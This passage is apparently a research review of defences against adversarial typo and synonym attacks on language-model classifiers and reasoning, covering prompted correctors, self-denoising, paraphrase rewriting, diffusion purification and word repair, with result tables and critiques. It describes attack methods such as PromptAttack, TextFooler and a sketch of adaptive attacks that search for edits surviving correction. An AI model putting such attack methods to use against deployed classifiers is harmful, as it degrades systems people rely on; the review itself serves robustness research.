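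*Large Language Model Sentinel* (Lin and Zhao, 2024) reports a more detailed test. Its corrector, LLAMOS, is a language model whose prompt describes the input, the classification task and the goal. The model is instructed to leave ordinary sentences unchanged, alter as few characters as possible, fix clear spelling errors and remove redundant symbols. It may also replace, add or delete words where necessary.

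The attack, PromptAttack, uses a language model to write altered texts. It combines nine kinds of changes to characters, words or sentences, and a stronger version also gives examples to the attacking model. The table shows the share of attacks on GPT-3.5 that succeeded. MNLI has two test sets, one with the genres in its training data and one with new genres.

| Task | Attack success | With LLAMOS | Recovery | Success with examples | With LLAMOS | Recovery |
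|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.0% | 23.8% | 58% | 75.2% | 48.9% | 35% |
| RTE | 34.3% | 8.9% | 74% | 36.1% | 9.6% | 73% |
| QQP | 37.0% | 16.1% | 56% | 39.6% | 16.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 40.4% | 11.7% | 71% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 71% |
| MNLI, same genres | 44.0% | 17.7% | 60% | 46.0% | 19.1% | 59% |
| MNLI, new genres | 43.5% | 5.7% | 87% | 44.1% | 7.7% | 82% |

One prompt template therefore helped on six test sets without any training. However, the two MNLI rows share a task, and there is no obvious reason why a prompted corrector should do so much better on the new genres. Differences of this size between other rows may not mean much either.

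It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from repairing the text, since some of it may come from the corrector classifying the text a second time. The prompt tells the corrector to modify an attacked sentence "so that it is classified as the correct label", so the corrector has to work out the label and then write a sentence that makes that label obvious.

LLAMOS sometimes missed attacks that added conspicuous characters, so Lin and Zhao used a follow-up prompt that specified the unwanted content. This adds little work, but someone has to recognise the attack first, which makes the defence less general.

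### Frozen and fine-tuned self-denoising

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared a general corrector with a version trained on attacks. They altered the model's instruction rather than the text it has to classify. In their example, TextFooler changed "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" to "Estimating the emotion of the given text", while DeepWordBug produced "Evaluane the sentiment". The same instruction precedes every text in the test, so one bad edit can affect all the answers.

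In self-denoising, the model corrects its own instruction before using it. The researchers tested two models, Llama 3 (the 8-billion-parameter version) and Flan-T5 Large, with these correctors:

- The frozen corrector is the model as released. Its prompt contains three pairs of altered and original instructions and a list of words to leave alone.
- The fine-tuned corrector uses the same prompt, but the researchers also trained a small set of added weights on 2,882 pairs of altered and original texts.

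Both correctors can run up to five times, stopping early if the instruction no longer changes. A developer needs to do this only once per instruction, so it adds little computation.

The fine-tuned corrector was trained on pairs from QQP, MNLI, RTE and MRPC and tested on CoLA, QNLI and SST-2. It was not trained on the test tasks, but its training included both attacks, so it is specific to a set of attacks rather than to a domain.

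Agrawal and colleagues measured the performance drop rate, the share of accuracy that a system loses when the instruction changes:

drop rate = 1 − (accuracy with altered instruction / accuracy with original instruction)

Lower is better. Each row in the table averages over all the other conditions.

| Results for | No defence | Frozen, one pass | Frozen, repeated | Fine-tuned, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
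| TextFooler | 17.4% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 7.7% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Flan-T5 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| CoLA | 10.2% | 5.7% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| QNLI | 14.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 6.2% |
| SST-2 | 13.4% | 7.7% | 6.5% | 3.6% |

On average, the frozen corrector reduced the drop rate by 44.3% and the fine-tuned one by 59.2%. Fine-tuning improved results on word replacements but worsened them on typos. A plausible reason is that ordinary training text contains many typos, so language models can already correct them, whereas "Estimating the emotion" is correct English and the model has to learn to treat it as a possible attack. Another method trained on the same pairs, which adjusts the model's internal representation of altered instructions, shows a similar pattern. It beat the frozen corrector on TextFooler (11.3%) and did worse on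 DeepWordBug (5.3%).

The drop rate also flatters the fine-tuned corrector slightly, because it compares each system with its own clean accuracy. With original instructions, average accuracy was 80.1% without a defence, 80.0% with the frozen corrector and 79.1% with the fine-tuned one. Combining these averages with the drop rates gives rough attacked accuracies:

| Attack | No defence | Frozen, repeated | Recovery | Fine-tuned, repeated | Recovery |
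|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 66.2 | 70.0 | 28% | 73.4 | 52% |
| DeepWordBug | 73.9 | 78.8 | 79% | 76.7 | 45% |

The fine-tuned corrector leads by only about 0.7 points averaged over the two attacks, and it trails by 0.9 on original instructions. By this estimate, it would be the better choice only if attackers altered more than about 57% of instructions. Neither lead is certain, because the comparison uses 36 combinations of instruction and model per attack and the researchers give no confidence intervals.

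Agrawal and colleagues also tried replacing an instruction's ten most important words with the words that made the sentence most predictable, but this raised the drop rate by 16.3%. McDermott and colleagues got much better results with Mask-Defense, which also relies on predictability, perhaps because it makes fewer and more cautious replacements.

Instructions are an easy test in one respect, because they contain little specialist vocabulary and vary little between tasks. "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text", for example, looks much like an instruction for checking grammar. The experiment therefore compares general with attack-specific correction but does not show how well either works in an unfamiliar domain.

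### Rewriting the whole text

Jiang and colleagues corrected the classified texts themselves, and instead of looking for altered words, they rewrote everything. Three prompts ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for different versions of each text:

- A paraphrase keeps the meaning but removes distinctive style and complicated syntax.
- A summary keeps only the key points.
- A back-translation goes into another language and back to English.

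The classifier labels all three versions, and the majority label wins. On AG News, which has four topics, all three labels can differ. In that case, the researchers recommend using the summary's label, because summarising worked best against attacks, although its effect on clean text was less consistent.

For developers who can't send their data to an outside company, Jiang and colleagues also trained three copies of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites. The table shows recovery for both versions and for ATINTER, and its last row shows the change in clean accuracy.

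| Attack | SST-2, ATINTER | SST-2, GPT-4o | SST-2, GPT-2 | AG News, ATINTER | AG News, GPT-4o | AG News, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 14% | 97% | 92% | 18% | 88% | 74% |
| PWWS | 16% | 88% | 81% | 41% | 92% | 84% |
| TextBugger | 22% | 96% | 82% | 43% | 87% | 80% |
| TextFooler | 22% | 85% | 80% | 74% | 89% | 84% |
| Clean text, change in points | −0.7 | +0.4 | −2.9 | −0.7 | −2.2 | −5.8 |

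GPT-4o recovered at least 85% of the accuracy lost to typos and synonyms in every comparison, on both film reviews and news. ATINTER recovered between 14% and 74%. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o can serve as a general corrector, although it comes from only two familiar benchmarks, with 277 texts per comparison.

On clean text, the defence's effect on accuracy varies more. It correctly classifies one more review on SST-2, but on AG News it correctly classifies six fewer articles with GPT-4o and sixteen fewer with GPT-2. If the four attacks were equally common, the GPT-2 version would raise overall accuracy on AG News only when attackers altered more than about one article in ten, and the GPT-4o version only when they altered more than about one in 26. The prompts may also suit these datasets better than others, because Jiang and colleagues chose them in small trials that measured performance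 on clean and attacked text.

The GPT-2 models outperform ATINTER, which is surprising because they were never trained on attacks. One explanation is that rewriters rarely need to recover the original word, since attacks that stop at their first success are easy to undo. ATINTER learned to leave ordinary text unchanged, which protects clean accuracy but probably also leaves many attacks uncorrected.

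Agrawal and colleagues' attack kept searching for more damaging edits after its first success, until it ran out of queries or permitted changes. That may be one reason their frozen corrector recovered so much less from TextFooler, although the models and the attacked texts also differed.

Paraphrasing usually preserves sentiment and topic, but it can lose details that other tasks depend on. If a rewriter changed "some" to "most" in an MNLI pair, the correct answer could change. A prompt that removes distinctive style would be useless with a classifier that identifies an author or a dialect. Jiang and colleagues did not test such tasks.

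### Whether the attacks were adaptive

None of these experiments included a full adaptive attack. Jiang and colleagues prepared their attacks against the undefended classifiers, and Agrawal and colleagues altered each instruction before passing it to the corrector. Jiang and colleagues claim resilience to "adaptive attacks", but they mainly mean attackers who switch between known methods.

Lin and Zhao came closest to testing a corrector against an attacker that searches for edits that survive correction. They used a second language model as the attacker. It received LLAMOS's corrected sentence and its label, and could change at most two letters to make the classifier fail again. LLAMOS then corrected the new sentence, and the two models continued to take turns. Neither completely beat the other. However, the attacker's prompt did not include how LLAMOS would change the new sentence, so the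 attacker could not search for edits that would survive correction.

A program like TextFooler could run such a search by sending each candidate through the rewriter before scoring it. Against Jiang and colleagues' system, the attack would still be possible but slower and more expensive, because every candidate would require three GPT-4o rewrites, and the rewrites may vary from one query to the next.

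The same gap exists for defences inspired by diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise step by step. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes three such defences for text classifiers. All of them add noise to the input and then remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise:

- Text Adversarial Purification hides some of the words and lets a masked language model fill the gaps.
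- MaskPure does the same with randomly chosen words and repeats the process several times.
- DiffuseDef works on vectors instead of words. It sits between the model's encoder and the final classification layer, adds random noise to the encoder's output, removes the noise in steps and combines several results.

The first two can fill the gaps with a general language model, and MaskPure needs no adversarial training of the classifier. Like a prompted corrector, they rely mostly on knowledge of ordinary text.

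In June 2026, the survey found no published diffusion-based attack that adapted to any of the three defences and broke it. Researchers have already tested image defences with adaptive attacks. DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, looked robust until other researchers computed gradients through its whole cleaning process. According to the survey, this reduced DiffPure's measured accuracy under attack by about 20% on one image benchmark and 10% on another. More generally, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires* (2025) states that most new defences without formal guarantees later proved flawed, often under attack methods that already existed when the defences were published.

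The survey's finding is narrow. It covers work on diffusion models and lists only four diffusion-based attacks on text, so it could have missed an adaptive attack of another kind. It also does not review self-denoising, LLAMOS or prompted paraphrasing. For those defences, the image results are only an analogy, and an imperfect one, because an attacker can't compute gradients through written words as easily as through pixels. The text defences still need adaptive tests, as the image defences do.

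Using a language model inside a defence complicates formal guarantees. *CluCERT* (2025) criticises an earlier method for relying on a language model's word replacements, which nobody can verify and which may not fit the context. *CluCERT* instead takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of related words, and checks their similarity.

### Specialist text

Film reviews and news are poor tests of whether a general corrector damages rare terms. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing*, Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues (2026) had seven open models correct 31 real reports from a Japanese cancer hospital. They first inserted typos at random, with a probability of 0.1, by deleting, adding or swapping characters or choosing the wrong Chinese character for a word. A pathologist counted the results by hand.

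Changing a typo to another wrong word lowered both precision and recall. The last column counts cases where a model lost or distorted a whole phrase or sentence.

| Model | Extra medical training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Large deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 75.9 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 1 |
| MedGemma 27B | Yes | 82.7 | 57.8 | 68.0 | 0 |
| SIP-jmed | Yes | 71.3 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 4 |
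| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | No | 74.3 | 69.2 | 71.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | No | 67.2 | 73.5 | 70.2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 55.9 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 65.1 | 61.1 | 63.0 | 1 |

Even the model with the highest F1 missed three in ten typos, and about a quarter of its changes were wrong. In a pathology report, a wrong change could alter a diagnosis.

Kawai and colleagues conclude that medical training helps with typos. The clearest evidence is the comparison at the top of the table between Gemma 3 and MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training. MedGemma made fewer wrong changes and fixed slightly more typos. But when the researchers averaged the scores report by report, its lead in F1 shrank from 5 points to 1, and a larger general model beat both. SIP-jmed sometimes corrected pathology terms that every other model missed, but it also lost or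 distorted the most text. In the abstract, Kawai and colleagues also write that "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, have an advantage in typo correction. The table doesn't support this, since the thinking version of Qwen3-Next has a lower F1 than the ordinary one.

The typos were random and no classifier was run on the corrected text, so these figures can't be used to work out how much accuracy a classifier would recover after an attack. There seem to be no published tests of this kind on legal text, or on code with 2026 models.

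A general model can also receive domain knowledge through its prompt. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) used 3,848 clinical texts, some of which contained a deliberate error such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment. When the prompt included similar examples, retrieved separately for each text, models changed fewer accurate sentences. These errors were factual rather than typos, but the same method could show a corrector how specialists in a field write their terms, using a collection of domain text and no retraining.

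Another way to reduce unnecessary changes is to ask the model for several corrections and keep only the individual edits that enough of them share. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), this improved a score that weights precision more than recall and made results less dependent on the wording of the prompt. Voting should remove mistakes that a model makes only occasionally, but if the model replaces the same rare term every time, voting will keep the wrong edit.

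## Repairing words before a model reasons

A classifier can often misread a word or two of a film review and still get the sentiment right, because other words convey it too. Misreading a word in a maths problem is more likely to lead to a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues measured how much typos harm language models' performance on reasoning tasks, then tested whether repairing the words first would help. Their repair program restored about two thirds of the misspelled words, but accuracy did not reliably improve.

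### What one typo in ten words costs

The main experiment used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.5. It covered four benchmarks:

- BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work.
- HellaSwag asks how a text continues.
- GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

A program picked one word in ten at random and either replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapped two adjacent letters. The table shows the average loss in accuracy across the four models, in percentage points.

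| Benchmark | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Added fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 9.2 | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| PIQA | 16.3 | 16.2 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 13.6 | 14.9 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K | 12.9 | 24.2 | 0.4 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is the most vulnerable. Their results clearly support this for swapped letters, but with neighbouring-key typos, three of the four models lost more on PIQA than on GSM8K. When the program altered three words in ten, performance fell most on GSM8K under both kinds of typo.

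Other studies also find losses, but the sizes vary. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that, at a typo rate of 0.7, the strongest models lost about 5 to 7 points on GSM8K and weaker ones lost 18 to 19. In *LANTERN* (2026), typos steadily lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

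### Attention drawn to fragments

A language model processes each token by combining information from the tokens before it, and attention weights determine how much each one contributes. The fragments of a misspelled word often receive a disproportionate share of attention, which Zhu and colleagues call attention diversion. In one GSM8K problem, typos raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63. The fragments received 67% of the attention in the layers examined, and Llama answered 4 instead of 14.

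To test whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers compared versions of 500 GSM8K problems with nearly equal numbers of tokens. Llama scored 69.4% on the originals, 66.2% with neutral padding, 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos and 68.2% with swapped letters. These results only weakly support their account, because swaps broke up as many words as mistyped keys but lowered the score less than padding did. It's also unclear why swaps lowered Llama's score by 1.2 points here but by 27.8 in the main experiment, at the same typo rate.

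In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran the models on misspelled problems but replaced part of their internal state with values from a run on the original text. Restoring only the attention lowered accuracy significantly further in three of the four models, while restoring only the token vectors raised it significantly in one. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the accuracy lost to misspelling in three models. They conclude that a repair has to fix both at once. That recovery is unsurprising, because restoring both comes close to giving the model the original text. The harm from restoring attention alone is more informative, since it shows that correcting the attention doesn't help if the words the model attends to are still wrong.

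Attention to fragments can also help a model. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split correctly spelled text into single characters and found that models rebuild whole words internally. When the researchers blocked attention between the characters of a word in the early layers, the models rebuilt fewer words and answered fewer questions correctly.

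Fragmentation hurts performance even without typos. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept every letter of GSM8K problems but changed how the text was split into tokens. Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.7 points when the text was split at random and 16.0 when it was split into single characters. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, the same model lost 27.8 points when one word in ten had swapped letters. The swapped letters probably do harm beyond the fragmentation they cause, though the two experiments used different prompts.

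### Flag, then replace

The repair program sees only the misspelled text. It has no access to the original and no list of the altered words. It works in three steps:

1. It checks each word for three warning signs. The first is rarity: the word is missing from the vocabulary or very infrequent. The second is surprisal, −log P(token | context), which is high when a small language model finds the word unlikely in its context. The third is fragmentation, an unusually high number of tokens per character.
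2. It flags the word if at least two of the three signs are present.
3. It replaces each flagged word with the most frequent vocabulary word within two edits.

A more cautious version allows only one edit and leaves the word alone if it finds no suitable candidate.

Zhu and colleagues tested the repair on GSM8K and BoolQ with swapped letters, using 100 examples for each of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Detection worked fairly well, with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for fragmentation alone. The program restored 67.0% of the misspelled words, and the cautious version 69.9%. But the repair did not significantly recover the lost accuracy in any of the eight combinations, and in one it significantly lowered accuracy further.

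The cautious version may have restored more words because undoing a swap takes only one edit, so allowing a second edit adds only wrong candidates.

The repair may have helped even though it produced no significant gain. On BoolQ, the typos had lowered accuracy by only 4 to 10 points, so even a perfect repair could have raised it by only that much. GSM8K is the better test because the losses there were larger.

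### How most words can be right and the answer wrong

A made-up problem reads, "Mia has 9 sweets and eats 3. How many does she have now?" The answer is 6. If a swap turns "eats" into "aets", the cautious repair finds both "eats" and "gets" one edit away and chooses "gets" because it is more common. The answer becomes 12. Every other word is correct and the new problem makes sense, so nothing in the text signals an error. Without the repair, the model might have guessed "eats" from the misspelling. The two-edit version would do no better, since it would choose a very common short word such as "as".

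Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation, arguing that a fragment at least shows that something is wrong, whereas a fluent wrong word changes the meaning with no sign of an error. They did not test this directly, and some evidence suggests that wrong words are often harmless. When they replaced words with similar-sounding ones, Llama 3.3 70B's score on GSM8K fell only from 95% to 93% or 94%. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, also found that wrongly chosen Japanese homophones did little harm to eleven models, while swapped and mistyped keys did more. However, some of their homophones are close in meaning, such as two words for "answer", and a homophone keeps the sound of the original as a clue, unlike "gets" in place of "eats".

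Small errors also add up over a whole problem. A 40-word problem with one typo per ten words has four misspelled words. If the program has an independent 67% chance of restoring each word, it restores all four in only 20% of such problems (0.67⁴).

The program also changes correct words. Zhu and colleagues report a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%, which appears to be the share of flagged words that had no typo. At that rate, the program would flag about one correct word in a 40-word problem. These changes may not be the main cause of the failure, because no version of the repair significantly lowered accuracy on unaltered text. But the program could flag correct words more often in misspelled text, where a typo can make the words around it look unlikely.

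The most important factor may be which words contain typos. When a swap altered a number in a GSM8K problem, a previously correct answer became wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when it altered only other words. Zhu and colleagues also tested problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Typos in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for typos in the irrelevant sentence. The amount of diverted attention did not predict which answers became wrong once the analysis accounted for altered numbers.

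A word list can't repair "84" if the original was "48", because both are valid numbers. A person would also read the wrong number, so this edit changes the problem, not just its spelling. No defence that sees only the altered text could therefore have recovered all of the lost accuracy. The same limit applies to synonym attacks that change the correct answer.

Typos can lower maths scores even when the numbers are left intact. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept all numbers free of typos, and the average maths score of their Qwen models still fell from around 40% to around 27% at a typo rate of 70%. Qwen3.5-9B fell much further in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, from 84.5% to 19.1% with only 30% of words mistyped. The two experiments used different models and languages, but the difference between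 the drops is consistent with altered numbers causing much of the damage.

Zhu and colleagues measured detection, restored words, false repairs and the effect of altered numbers. They did not trace wrong answers to individual replacements, so any estimate of how much each cause contributed is an inference. Pruthi and colleagues had already found with classifiers that the corrector with the fewest word errors does not always give the most protection. In reasoning tasks, counting restored words has another weakness, because it treats "sweets" and "eats" as equally important.

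### Language models as the repairer

The repair program used word frequencies and was not trained on the benchmarks' text. A corrector trained on maths problems might learn that people in them often eat sweets, and so choose "eats". Zhu and colleagues did not test such a corrector, so their result is only weak evidence about domain-specific correctors.

The word-list result doesn't cover language models used as correctors either, but the researchers tested two separately. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B corrected its own input, much as in self-denoising. In the other, the larger Llama 3.3 70B corrected the text first. The table compares their recovery with that of an ordinary spellchecker.

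| Corrector | BoolQ, neighbouring key | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, neighbouring key | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spellchecker | 30% | −10% | 13% | −29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −600% | −620% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 114% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The BoolQ figures are extreme partly because the initial losses were small, but self-correction did lower Llama's accuracy on mistyped BoolQ questions from 73% to 13%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to rewritten passages that lost information needed to answer the questions. Guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so many of the outputs may not have contained a usable answer.

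The larger model's failure on GSM8K is more surprising, because typos had lowered accuracy there by about 20 points and GPT-4o's rewrites had recovered most of the lost accuracy on film reviews and news. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many words the larger model restored. It may have left typos in place, or fixed the words but not the numbers.

Rewriting a problem before solving it can help when all the original letters are still there. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every character of GSM8K problems. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 43.4%. An instruction to remove the noise raised it to 66.0%, and a worked example of rewriting raised it to 78.8%, recovering 70% of the lost accuracy. The model only had to ignore the extra characters, whereas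 after a typo it must work out what the writer meant.

The closest replication of the failed repair is in Korean. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) ran 35,030 exam questions with typos through a general grammar corrector before giving them to four models. Korean keyboards enter the letters within each syllable block separately, so a single wrong key can produce another valid syllable. The corrector often left such errors alone, and it shortened one heavily misspelled question about "accounting information" to one about "information". The change in accuracy ranged from −2.2 to +0.5 points, depending on the model and the type of typo. On maths problems, the corrector produced empty or endlessly repeating text even when the input had no typos.

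Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy for every model and type of typo in the Korean experiment, but it also raised accuracy on unaltered questions. For mistyped letters, the gap in accuracy between unaltered and misspelled questions widened with reasoning in three of the four models. These results therefore don't necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with extended reasoning than without it.

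Lee and Lee also used detection without replacing any words. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state to recognise misspelled questions, and the model reasoned step by step only when the classifier detected typos. This kept most of the gain in accuracy on misspelled questions, and the models produced about 37% less text than when they reasoned about every question.
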